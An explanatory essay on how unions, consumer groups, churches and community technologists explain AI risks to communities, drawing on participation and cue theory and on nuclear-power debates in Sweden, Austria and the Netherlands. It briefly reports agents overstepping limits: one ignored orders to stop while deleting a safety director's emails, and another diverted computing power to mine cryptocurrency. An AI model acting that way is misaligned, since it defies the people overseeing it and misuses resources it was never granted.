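# Intermediary institutions that explain AI risks to affected communities

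## What intermediary institutions are and which AI decisions are at stake

In debates about AI risk, an intermediary is an organisation that explains technical matters to a community it has ongoing ties with and conveys that community's knowledge and demands to the people who build or regulate the technology. Unions, consumer groups, religious bodies and community technologists all do this to some degree. One example is National Nurses United, a US union of registered nurses whose executive director told the Senate that it represented nearly 225,000 of them (Castillo, 2023).

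*Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, explained to members the AI they were already working with, often without knowing it. It defined AI in plain terms as software that takes in large amounts of data, processes it and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, and then described how such software sets staffing. The hospital's records system uses nurses' chart entries to score each patient's acuity, meaning how much care the patient needs. Every four to five hours it predicts how many nurses the next shift will require. But nurses chart late when patients need them, and some work, such as the constant watching that continuous bladder irrigation requires, barely affects the score. The software can therefore rate a busy ward as quiet, and the hospital then sends too few nurses.

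The union also gathered information from its members by surveying 2,300 of them. About two-thirds of nurses said the computer's acuity scores did not match their own assessment, and 29 percent said they could not override the software when they disagreed with it. The survey covered roughly one member in a hundred, and nurses with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages are a weak guide to how common these problems are. The evidence on sepsis alerts is better because outsiders produced it. Hwang cited a study in which a widely used warning system missed more than 67 percent of sepsis cases. Epic, the records company that makes the system, disputes this picture. According to Scientific American, Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that a second version performs better.

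When management at Keck Medicine of USC, a California hospital system, announced a new acuity system, nurses demanded to bargain over it. As they prepared a picket, the hospital issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on hours of care.

Intermediary institutions translate in both directions, turning technical findings into terms a community can act on and the community's experience into terms developers and regulators can use. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to cross from one group to another. Roughly, it must bear on a choice the listener faces, be technically sound, and come from a process the listener regards as fair. A sound validation study may still mean nothing to a nurse until someone connects it to the alarm that keeps going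 off on the ward.

Nurses usually have no credentials in software, so what they know about how the software fails is lay expertise, meaning relevant knowledge that people without formal credentials in a field gain from experience or study. Patients are in a weaker position because they have no vote in the nurses' union, even though they belong to the affected community (the people who share exposure to a technology's effects, whether or not they use it).

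Like a sepsis alert, an intermediary can raise a false alarm about a harm that does not exist or fail to warn of one that does. The nurses' union also campaigns for legal minimums on nurse numbers (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*), so it has some reason to lean towards false alarms about staffing software. Its warning may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for outside evidence.

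### Four kinds of body

Unions have the most formal ties to their members. Workers join through a job, pay the dues that supply most of the union's income, and elect its officers. Unions range in size from a few thousand members to the 1.875 million of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT 2026). Members vote on many decisions, though turnout can be low. In December 2025 the British performers' union Equity asked 7,746 film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set, and Screen Daily reported that 75 percent voted and 99 percent of them said yes. When US screen actors voted in 2026 on a contract that included AI protections, more than 90 percent of the votes were in favour, but the broadcaster WAND put turnout at about 19 percent, so only about one eligible member in six approved it. The British government partly blames postal voting for low turnout and plans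 to allow electronic ballots, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Consumer groups test products, publish advice and lobby for buyers in general, most of whom have never joined. Their money comes from subscriptions, donations and grants. Some let paying members elect part of the board, but readers usually object by cancelling their subscriptions. The risk of cancellations pushes the groups to be useful and accurate, but puts much less pressure on them over the policy positions they take.

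Religious bodies see their members often, for reasons unrelated to technology. Donations fund most of them, supplemented by endowments or, in countries such as Germany, a church tax. Their accountability to members varies widely. A Baptist congregation can vote out its pastor, but Catholic parishioners cannot remove their bishop, whom the pope appoints. Few religious bodies have technical staff, so they mostly have to get AI expertise from outside.

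A community technologist is a person with technical skills who works for a neighbourhood, people or local group and answers to it. There may be no formal membership, and grants usually fund the work. *To be truly participative*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes two projects close to this model. In Malawi, researchers from New York University and local partners are building a voice system for reporting crises, and they want community councils to oversee its data, updates and deployment. In the Philippines, a collaboration with Kalinga State University is meant to give communities control over how their traditional knowledge is digitised. These are early experiments, and the costs of governance in Malawi (travel, translation, payments to participants) exceed a typical AI development budget. It is unclear what the councils could do once the grant runs out.

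Most members of these bodies will never study a technical question themselves. Instead, they use the body's position, such as an endorsement, as a cue for forming their own. How well this serves them depends on whether the body is both competent and on their side.

### Neighbouring institutions

The closest concept in the academic literature is the boundary organisation, a term from David Guston, a US scholar of science policy. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives three criteria for such an organisation: it creates opportunities to make things that scientists and politicians can both use, such as a model agreement for joint research; it involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate; and it has distinct lines of accountability to each side. One of the report's cases is the Health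 Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund to support and review research on air pollution.

A union fails the third criterion because it answers to its members and not to Epic. That helps when members need to trust the messenger, but it is a drawback when the other side has to accept the facts. Agricultural extension services, another of the workshop's cases, fall in between. They bring research to farmers and report farmers' needs to researchers, but farmers do not elect them.

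Journalists also explain risks, but their audience has not authorised them to negotiate on its behalf. Regulators answer to governments and can compel a company to hand over documents, which intermediaries mostly cannot. Company outreach teams may know the technology better than anyone, but they answer to the company. Developers do not always distinguish between these groups. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of the guides that companies and others publish for doing AI ethics, found that the guides grouped advocacy groups with clients, vendors, customers and journalists in one broad category, and gave little guidance on what any of them should do beyond "raising concerns".

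An intermediary can also drift towards being an outreach team for those who fund or employ it. It is captured when its message follows their interests. AFT (2026) announced a national safety and privacy standard for AI in schools jointly with Microsoft. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that Microsoft also funds the union's AI academy. The site is generally hostile to union leaderships, but its concern about the shared funder is fair. In December 2026, the union's president called for an immediate pause on frontier AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, which suggests some independence from vendors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Weingarten (2026), in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, also said that the call did not mean walking away from companies that accept binding safeguards,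 and such a pause would not affect classroom products.

### The risks, and who holds the evidence

Communities meet AI risks of very different sorts, and the evidence about them sits in different hands.

| Risk | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|
| Job loss | Employers know their staffing plans. Workers see which tasks are going. Statistical agencies count the jobs later. |
| Unfair automated decisions, such as a refused loan or benefit | The bank, employer or agency has the full record. Each applicant sees one result. |
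| Harmful chatbots | The developer has the conversation logs. Families, teachers and doctors see what happens to the user. |
| Data-centre costs | Utilities and local officials know the terms of the power and water deals. Residents have their bills. |
| Misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks | Developers' security teams, banks and police see patterns. Victims know their own case. |
| Models that act against instructions | Developers and a few outside testers have nearly all of it. |

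To find unfair decisions, an intermediary can collect a few hundred individual results and look for a pattern, which no one person can do. It can also ask for the records. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a campaign toolkit from a union of 117,000 educators, includes a member survey and sample information requests.

The risk of models acting against instructions is especially hard for intermediaries to explain, because their members have little experience to pool and the people who know most are the ones whose conduct is in question. Fortune (2026) described an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk while ignoring repeated commands to stop. It also described a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, an incident that no law required anyone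 to disclose. An intermediary therefore has to rely on developers, testers and the press, and mainly contributes judgement about whom to believe.

Unions disagree about which risks deserve members' attention. Weingarten's December statement centred on loss of human control. Entertainment unions were urging the public to stay focused on what was already happening, according to a report in The Verge reprinted in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026).

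### Where developers make alignment decisions

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and stay within the limits that people intend. Someone has to choose those goals and limits, and large developers do so at four points.

The first is the behaviour document, a developer's written statement of how its models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The Model Spec ranks instructions, so that a few hard safety rules override any request from a user or business customer, while defaults such as tone can be changed on request. Some entries are value judgements. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is meant to help without demanding an ethical justification. A cancer charity might well disagree with that. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*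 (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, a broad group of staff from different departments approves them, and public feedback has led to many revisions. The behaviour document is the easiest point for outsiders to influence, because the text is public and critics can point to the sentence they want changed.

After a model has learned from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further with examples and with feedback on its answers. Often people compare answers and say which is better, but sometimes the model does this itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explained how staff gave an earlier generation of Claude its personality. They wrote a list of traits, had the model generate relevant messages and several replies to each, and had it rank its replies by how well they fitted the traits. Staff used those rankings to train a second model to score answers, then used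 the scores to train Claude. The data included no human feedback, although researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. An outsider could have influenced that process only by influencing the list. Where developers use human raters, an outsider could in principle influence who the raters are and what instructions they get, but those choices are rarely public.

Training does not reliably make a model behave as the document describes. OpenAI gives several reasons, including that training can lag behind a new version of the text and that a model can behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation. An outside group that gets a sentence changed therefore still has to check whether the model's behaviour has changed.

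Developers test their own models before release. OpenAI, for example, has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. Intermediaries can contribute tests at this stage. A nurse can write a realistic test about a deteriorating patient that an engineer would not think of. Developers can ignore such a test, but it takes little effort to run, and a bad result is awkward to leave unexplained.

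Company leaders make the last decision, whether to release a system. Outsiders have little direct say in it, but they can press for laws that set conditions on release or persuade large buyers, such as hospitals and school districts, to refuse a product. The Keck nurses' memo is a related case. It changed who has the final say when the software is wrong, but not the software or its training. Much of the power intermediaries have today is likewise over how an employer uses a system, not over the developer's own choices.

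### Arnstein's ladder and two questions

Public input means views gathered from people outside a company or government to inform a decision. Its quality varies widely, and the standard scale for it comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). The article drew on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which Arnstein had advised on citizen participation. It defined participation as power and set out eight rungs. The bottom two (manipulation and therapy) serve to "educate" or "cure" people. The next three (informing, consultation and placation) are tokenism, because people may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents negotiate as equals, hold the majority of seats or run the programme.

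Arnstein admitted that her ladder simplifies real life, where there might be 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The ladder still describes AI projects fairly well. *To be truly participative* cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, most of which only consulted people on narrow details of implementation.

Arnstein's ladder does not measure understanding separately, though many of her examples involve it. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most had answered "without knowing what their options were", and Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents had time to study the city's application for federal money, which was more than 400 pages long, and rewrote the section on their own role. They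 won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a veto over plans going to the city council, and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners. These residents gained both knowledge and power, but a community can gain one without the other.

Public input is informed when participants know which decision is open, what the options are and the likely drawbacks of each. It is symbolic when it has no traceable way of changing the decision, even if it is well informed. For example, a developer might be deciding whether its chatbot should answer home-care workers who ask about a patient's medicine dose or send them to a pharmacist. Workers who understand both options and their drawbacks would still be giving symbolic input if it had no traceable way of changing the developer's choice.

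| | Input could change the decision | Input could not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants understood it | The carers' union brings in a pharmacist for two evenings. Members compare sample answers and learn how often each option goes wrong. The developer has promised in writing to follow their vote or publish its reasons for refusing. | Members spend the same two evenings and send in the same vote. The developer settled the matter a month earlier and replies with a thank-you letter. |
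| Participants did not understand it | A poll in the app asks, "Should the assistant help carers with medicines?" Most tap yes, and the developer switches the answers on. Nobody had mentioned wrong doses. | The developer invites carers to a launch party and collects comment cards, which staff never read. |

The comment cards waste an evening, but the poll is arguably worse because it puts patients at risk and lets the developer say that carers asked for it.

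Understanding and influence are both matters of degree, and they call for different evidence. Judging understanding requires looking at what participants learned, perhaps by testing them, while judging influence requires comparing the decision before and after. Anyone can make that comparison for a public behaviour document by reading two versions side by side, but it is close to impossible for training data that nobody outside the company has seen.

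## When relying on an intermediary leaves people better informed

The best-known theory of when relying on someone else's cue serves people well comes from the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins. *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) addresses the old worry that voters know too little to govern themselves. It argues that people who know little can still choose sensibly if they can learn from someone who knows more.

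Lupia's (2004) lecture describes the core of a model in which a voter must choose between two options and a speaker, who may lie, calls one of them better or worse. The voter is unsure what the speaker wants and knows. With nothing else in place, the speaker persuades the voter only if the voter thinks that the speaker is knowledgeable and that they have common interests. A nurse will therefore ignore her union's warning about an acuity score if she thinks the union knows nothing about software or only wants a bargaining chip.

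Lupia lists verification, penalties for lying, and visible costly effort as outside forces that can make up for doubts about a speaker. Jurors often believe a witness they have never met because lawyers will cross-examine the witness and a lie can lead to prosecution. A union whose members give up a day's pay to strike over a staffing system probably believes what it says about the system. A press release is weaker evidence of belief because it costs almost nothing.

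A community member who believes that a group is competent and on her side is equally easy to persuade whether or not she is right about the group. But she learns from it only if she is right, and if she is wrong, she will end up worse informed than if she had ignored it.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a warning should change a listener's mind. Let *p* be the chance that a risk is serious before anyone speaks, *h* the chance that a group warns when the risk is serious, and *f* the chance that it warns when the risk is not. After a warning, the chance that the risk is serious is

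*p* × *h* ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Suppose that *p* is 20 percent, and that three groups comment on new technologies. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Warns if serious | Warns if not serious | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which warns about nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| B, which leans towards caution | 90% | 20% | 53% | 3% |
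| C, which gains from the technology | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 technologies carry a serious risk. Group A warns about 180 of those and about 720 of the harmless ones. Only 20% of its warnings are right, the same as the share of technologies that are risky, so its warnings carry no information. Group B also warns about 180 of the risky technologies but only about 160 of the harmless ones, so a little over half of its 340 warnings are right. Group C issues 96 warnings, and 80 of them are right, but its silence is poor reassurance because it misses the other 120 serious risks.

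Whether group B or group C is more useful depends on what the listener already leans towards. If refusing a new system would have serious drawbacks for a union branch, its members might refuse only when they put the chance of serious harm above 60 percent. Group C's warning would raise their estimate above that level, but group B's would not. If refusing has few drawbacks and members would do it at anything above 10 percent, they start out refusing, and group C cannot change that by warning or by staying silent. Group B can, because its silence lowers their estimate to 3 percent.

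The political scientist Randall Calvert showed formally, in *The value of biased information* (1985), that a rational decision-maker can have good reason to seek out biased advice, even when it is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an adviser who goes against a known bias alerts the leader to a danger more clearly than a neutral adviser could. So members who listen mostly to friendly sources are not necessarily foolish, but this reasoning holds only if those sources sometimes bring unwelcome news.

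The percentages in the table are fixed, but real advisers adjust what they say depending on who else is advising. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to drop the aligned one, because that keeps the informed one truthful. With still more bias, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. The model suggests that consulting every available adviser isn't always best, though it concerns a single leader and may not carry over to a union committee hearing from both its own officers and a vendor's engineers.

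Agreement between groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. If B and C both warn and their errors are unrelated, the chance of serious harm rises to about 96 percent, but if both are repeating the same company disclosure, the second warning adds almost no information.

### How warnings grow and shrink on the way

Few warnings reach people straight from the source. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) used communications theory to describe how information about a hazard changes as it passes through "amplification stations", including scientists, news media, public agencies, activist organisations and opinion leaders within social groups. Each station filters and interprets the information, attaches values to it and passes on an altered message. They suggested that risks grow when there is a lot of information, when experts argue in public, when reports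 are dramatic, and when the wording calls up strong images (such as "dump" for a waste facility). People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have further effects. After bacteria turned up in Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, Switzerland ordered 200 tons of it burned. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent.

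The process can also weaken public concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues named indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and a carcinogen in peanut butter as serious hazards that the public took too lightly. This weakening can start with experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under public pressure over food and groundwater, focused on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source, but the public heard about the cancer risks of exposure through food and water, not through air.

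Kasperson and colleagues also held that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts. That is hard to reconcile with their own examples, since calling the response to radon too weak requires some estimate of the harm radon does. An intermediary also needs such an estimate to call something a false alarm. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet predict which risks society would amplify and which it would play down, and their framework is better for describing a scare afterwards than for forecasting one. Researchers have since observed part of this process in laboratory experiments. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite one in which a message about a controversial topic passed along a chain of people, and the risk it conveyed grew on the way.

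### What the sheep farmers knew

In these accounts information mostly flows from experts to everyone else. The best-known case of experts failing to learn from lay people comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where the sociologist Brian Wynne and colleagues interviewed hill sheep farmers in the late 1980s. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) recounts how thunderstorms in May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on upland Britain. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists predicted that the ban would last about three weeks, but it became indefinite.

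The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. The fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so grass took it up and the sheep ate it again. The scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell. Farmers who did so ran short of the valley grass that the next year's flock depended on, and some lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

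The farmers knew things that the scientists needed. One trial tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would reduce contamination. The researchers fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. Farmers objected that these sheep were used to roaming the open fell and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The researchers ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

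The farmers' record is more mixed on where the caesium came from. Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where the authorities had been secretive about a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half had come from there, and that the rest included fallout from weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were right to doubt the scientists' certainty, but those who thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong.

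When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the fire. They were judging the institution by its record, much as a listener in Lupia and McCubbins's model would. Wynne listed the tests that lay people apply to science: whether its predictions work, whether scientists take account of other available knowledge, whether they accept criticism and admit mistakes, who employs them, and how they have behaved before. A person can check all of these without a degree in physics. The interviews are better evidence of how farmers explained their distrust than of what caused it, and Wynne is plainly on the farmers' side, but the soil error and the failed trial do not depend on the interviews.

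Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, describes how farmers later came to rely on go-betweens they knew personally: farmers' union officials, auctioneers, local ministry staff and scientists from a nearby research institute who were open about what they did not know. The union won compensation payments, and farmers helped take measurements and discussed the results, but trust in central government never recovered.

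The restrictions lasted 26 years, until June 2012. By then, surveys indicated that people who ate a lot of the lamb received an average dose below 0.09 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Consultation had tended to prolong the restrictions because monitoring every sheep protected the lamb's reputation. The push to reconsider them came from new international guidance on radiation protection. Nisbet, who worked on the 1997 consultation, counts the process as a success. It restored the farmers' dignity and kept consumers' confidence, but the people involved trusted one another for years without settling whether the restrictions were still needed.

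### Whose experience counts as expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argued that the Cumbrian case does not justify giving the public a larger part in technical decisions generally. They agreed that expertise extends beyond people with certificates, but argued that their field could no longer say where it stopped. They rejected "lay expertise" as an oxymoron and regarded the Cumbrian farmers as experts whose skill no certificate recognised. They held that such experts exist in small specialist groups, not throughout the population, and that a scientist outside his or her own specialism has no more technical authority than any other citizen.

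Collins and Evans separated two grounds for taking part in a decision. Specialist experience gives a person a claim to be heard on the technical question, while being a citizen or having a stake gives a person political rights that do not depend on special knowledge. They also distinguished contributory expertise, which belongs to those who do the work, from interactional expertise, which allows an art critic, for example, to judge and discuss art without making any. A union's technology officer mostly needs interactional expertise. Looking back, Collins and Evans say that their theory can be used against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of it.

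In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"* (2008), Wynne replied to Collins and Evans that he had never mainly been arguing about how much lay people know. He argued that public disputes over technology are often about which questions matter, and that officials who ask "what is the risk?" have already settled that. Treating a dispute as a "risk issue" implies that people who still object must have misunderstood the science. Collins and Evans would leave the choice of questions to democratic politics, but Wynne thought politics could not be separated so neatly from science, because that choice is already built into what officials present as science.

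Both sides have a point, but their points matter at different stages. In the case of the chatbot that answers home-care workers' questions about medicines, a pharmacist is better placed than most carers to say how often its answers are wrong, while carers are better placed to say what people type at eleven at night with a patient in pain. Whether the chatbot should replace a telephone line to a pharmacist is a separate question from how often it makes errors. Unless someone raises that question, a careful study of the error rates will leave it out, and so will an intermediary that only passes on technical findings.

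### Speaking for people

Wynne's argument gives intermediaries a second job, saying what their members care about, which raises the question of who gave them the right to do so. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) proposed treating representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject, arguing that political theorists had treated it too much as a fact that elections produce. Unelected groups, campaigners and rock stars make claims to represent others all the time.

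In Saward's scheme, the maker of a claim puts forward a subject that stands for an object, which relates to a referent, and offers the claim to an audience. When the head of National Nurses United told the Senate how many nurses the union represented, she was the maker and the union was the subject. The object was a picture of nurses, say as defenders of their patients. The referent was the actual nurses, who differ among themselves and some of whom may like the software. The audience was the senators and any nurse who was listening. A gap between the picture and the real people is unavoidable, because anyone who speaks for a group has to choose what to emphasise. Saward warned that a claim can silence the people it describes by taking over their voice, but it also gives them something to dispute, since they can always challenge the maker's right to say what they want.

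The 2006 article mainly set out to describe how representation works. Saward later argued, as he summarises in *Making Representations*, that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. So acceptance by the senators would not be enough, and nurses cannot accept a claim on behalf of patients. A randomly selected citizens' panel avoids part of this problem because it claims to represent the public by resembling it, although it has no members who could remove it.

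Silence is a poor sign of acceptance. Cumbrian farmers had seemed content with Sellafield for decades, but many had private doubts that they kept out of media interviews because they had relatives and neighbours who worked there. Acceptance also doesn't show that an intermediary is accurate, since members could fully accept a group that warns about everything.

### Predictions, and why AI is a harder case

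Taken together, these theories make several predictions that the record of older technologies, and experiments on voters and patients, could contradict:

- Warnings that cost the speaker something should be right more often than routine ones, and should persuade more people. A union warning about its own members' industry is a good test.
- Groups that publish their evidence, or pay a price for false claims, should be more accurate than groups that do neither, even if members trust both equally.
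- Trusted groups should move opinion whether or not they are right.
- Members' experience should improve decisions about things they handle every day, and add much less elsewhere.
- Groups should be slow to speak up when a warning would threaten their own members' jobs.

AI makes the conditions for learning harder to meet. The farmers could stand next to the man with the radiation counter. Once they saw 13 or 14 sheep fail the test, then only three when he measured them again, which showed them how much official figures could vary. When an AI model acts against instructions, only its developer and a few testers can observe it directly, so verification, the most useful of Lupia's outside forces, is mostly missing. Several groups may also issue warnings or reassurances that look independent but rest on the same company report.

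Rapid change is a problem because listeners learn how far to trust a group from its record. Suppose group B still warns about 90 percent of serious risks, but its knowledge has gone out of date and it now also warns about 45 percent of harmless ones. Its warning should raise members' estimate of the chance of serious harm to only 33 percent, but members who rely on its old record will raise theirs to 53 percent. Developers often replace a model within months, so a union's guide to a chatbot's faults may describe a version that no one uses any more. Collins and Evans observed that politics moves faster than scientific consensus, and AI can change faster than either.

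These difficulties are worse for some risks than for others. Nurses can compare an acuity score with the patient in front of them on every shift, and can do so again if the vendor changes the software. If the theory is right, intermediaries should do best with systems like this one, and worst with loss of control over advanced models.

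## Public debates on nuclear power and genetic engineering

Before AI, governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power and then with genetic engineering. Few people could inspect the technology, and many of those who could worked for the companies and institutes developing it. Several European governments and one American city tried to inform the public before deciding what to do. Dorothy Nelkin, a Cornell University sociologist, studied the early attempts in *Technological decisions and democracy* (1977) and in later work with Michael Pollak. In some of these cases, unions, churches and political parties did much of the explaining, while in others they only demanded a debate or took sides.

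### Sweden's study circles

Swedes barely argued about nuclear power until the early 1970s. The country's largest environmental organisation had even asked for reactors to be built faster, to spare the last wild rivers from hydroelectric dams. Arne Kaijser, in a history of European nuclear power edited by Astrid Mignon Kirchhof, credits the change mainly to Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics. Alfvén had sat on the board of Sweden's Atomic Energy Company before he began to warn about reactor safety, waste and weapons. He won over the leader of the Centre Party, Thorbjörn Fälldin, and the party soon followed. This fits the prediction that a warning persuades more people when the speaker has something to lose by giving it, although young activists were also bringing the same arguments home from the United States.

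In 1973 Sweden's parliament called for studies of the risks before any decision on new nuclear plants. The government then paid for public education through study circles, small groups that meet regularly to read and discuss a subject, usually without a teacher. Adult education associations run these circles. The largest association belongs to the labour movement, and others have ties to churches, white-collar unions or political parties, so people heard about reactors from organisations they already knew. About 8,000 circles studied energy, each for around ten hours. They had some 80,000 members in a country of eight million.

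The government seems to have hoped that learning more would make people worry less. Instead, the circles mostly reported that their members were still uncertain. Nobody tested what members had learned, so it is hard to tell whether they were uncertain because they understood how difficult the question was or because they were confused.

The Energy Bill of 1975 planned 13 reactors by 1990, down from the 24 that the industry and government had expected a few years earlier. This reduction can't clearly be credited to the circles, because the oil crisis had changed forecasts of demand, the second-largest party now opposed nuclear power, and the government had never said what it would do with the circles' reports. The circles did moderately well at helping participants understand the choice, but poorly at giving them a way to change it.

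Sweden's Social Democrats lost power in 1976, partly over nuclear power, and agreed to a referendum after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The anti-nuclear campaign had expected a choice between expansion and closure, but parliament put three options on the ballot. Line 3 would close the six working reactors within ten years. Lines 1 and 2 both allowed twelve reactors and an eventual phase-out, and differed mainly on public ownership. Line 2 won with 39.1 percent, against 38.7 percent for Line 3 and 18.9 percent for Line 1. All six extra reactors were running by 1985. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing all twelve, then dropped the planned early closures in 1991. Voters had months of campaigning to learn from, but Line 2's slogan was "phasing out, but with reason", and some of its supporters may not have noticed that it would double the number of reactors.

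### Austria's campaign and the Zwentendorf vote

Austria began informing the public only after construction of a reactor had started at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The physicians' chamber of Lower Austria had issued an early warning in 1969 with a memorandum on radiation and health, but almost nobody took notice. Some of the other early critics came from a health movement with roots in racial hygiene, which probably did not help their cause. The protest broadened only in the mid-1970s, when students, conservationists and local groups joined. These groups held their own public discussions, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

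In October 1976 Austria's Social Democratic government began a series of meetings in ten cities, where experts argued for and against nuclear power. Open disagreement between experts lets an audience check each side's claims, but opponents took over several of the meetings. Christian Forstner, in the Kirchhof volume, quotes the files of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff described the Salzburg meeting as a "festival for professional demonstrators". They reported that 90 percent of the roughly 1,000 people at the Vienna meeting were opponents, who elected their own chairman and made discussion impossible. The agency exists partly to promote nuclear power, so its staff were hardly neutral, but Forstner also judges the campaign a failure. It even helped the opponents, because local groups had responded to the government's plans by forming a national federation.

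When the conservative People's Party, which generally favoured nuclear power, opposed starting up this plant, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum and promised to resign if he lost. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 percent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes according to the House of Austrian History. Kreisky stayed in office. A month later, parliament voted without dissent to ban nuclear power generation, and the finished plant never ran.

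Of the cases in this group, this one shows the clearest link between public input and a decision, but it is much less certain that the input was informed. Nobody appears to have measured what the meetings taught people. Some conservatives who liked nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of Kreisky. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost state, where people had long resented Vienna and had marched for years against a planned Swiss reactor across the border, 84.4 percent voted no.

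The vote also casts doubt on the idea that members follow their organisations. The trade unions and the employers' associations both backed the government, and Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, lists both among the defeated. Turnout was 64.1 percent, compared with more than 91 percent in parliamentary elections of the period, and Forstner blames the result partly on Social Democrats who stayed at home. The unions' endorsement seems to have kept some members from voting no without persuading them to vote yes.

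### The churches' call for a pause, and the Dutch debate

The World Council of Churches, which brings together Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, took up nuclear power in 1975 with a hearing for supporters and critics at Sigtuna in Sweden. In July 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island, it held a conference on faith and science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 400 delegates attended, roughly half of them scientists or engineers. They recommended a five-year halt to building new nuclear plants everywhere, mainly to give each country time for a public debate on the risks, costs and benefits, whereas most intermediaries issue a verdict. Their recommendation did not bind the member churches, and there is little evidence that any government acted on it. Pauses in construction during those years had other causes, such as court rulings in West Germany.

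Churches had more effect in the Netherlands. Hagendijk and Terpstra (2004), in *Technology, risk and democracy*, describe how the Synod of the Dutch Reformed Church, the union federation FNV and the association of municipalities jointly pressed for a national discussion in the late 1970s. Protest had already stalled a plan for three new plants. The government reluctantly agreed. Prime Minister Dries van Agt, already convinced of the need for nuclear power, said a public discussion was necessary "to drum this into the people".

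Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology*, notes that some participants in later European exercises tried to open the choice of technological future itself to debate. The Dutch organisers made more room for this than most. A nine-member steering committee with widely differing views on nuclear power ran the Broad Societal Discussion from 1981, and it declined to use the government's 1,200-page energy report as the starting point. In the first phase it invited evidence from anyone, received 3,952 responses and condensed them into about 400 contributions. It then held hearings where specialists argued over costs, risks and waste. It also paid organisations to develop their views. Neratoom, an industry consortium, received 1.7 million guilders, and the main anti-nuclear study group received 2.5 million, half of what it had asked for.

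The second phase, in 1983, took the material to local meetings, clubs and schools. A typical group spent two or three evenings on it, with slide shows and a printed guide, and then filled in a questionnaire. The steering committee's *Het Eindrapport van de Brede Maatschappelijke Discussie over Energiebeleid* (1984) counts roughly 19,000 people at local discussions, 14,000 in organisations, 3,000 in schools and 5,400 who asked for a questionnaire individually. The committee got back 25,635 questionnaires. The budget of 25 million guilders works out to nearly 1,000 guilders for each one returned, although it also paid for the hearings and reports.

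Of those who replied, 21 percent wanted more nuclear power, 47 percent wanted to close the two existing plants soon, and 30 percent wanted to keep those two and build no more for the time being. The committee recommended the last option, which it thought would be the most widely accepted.

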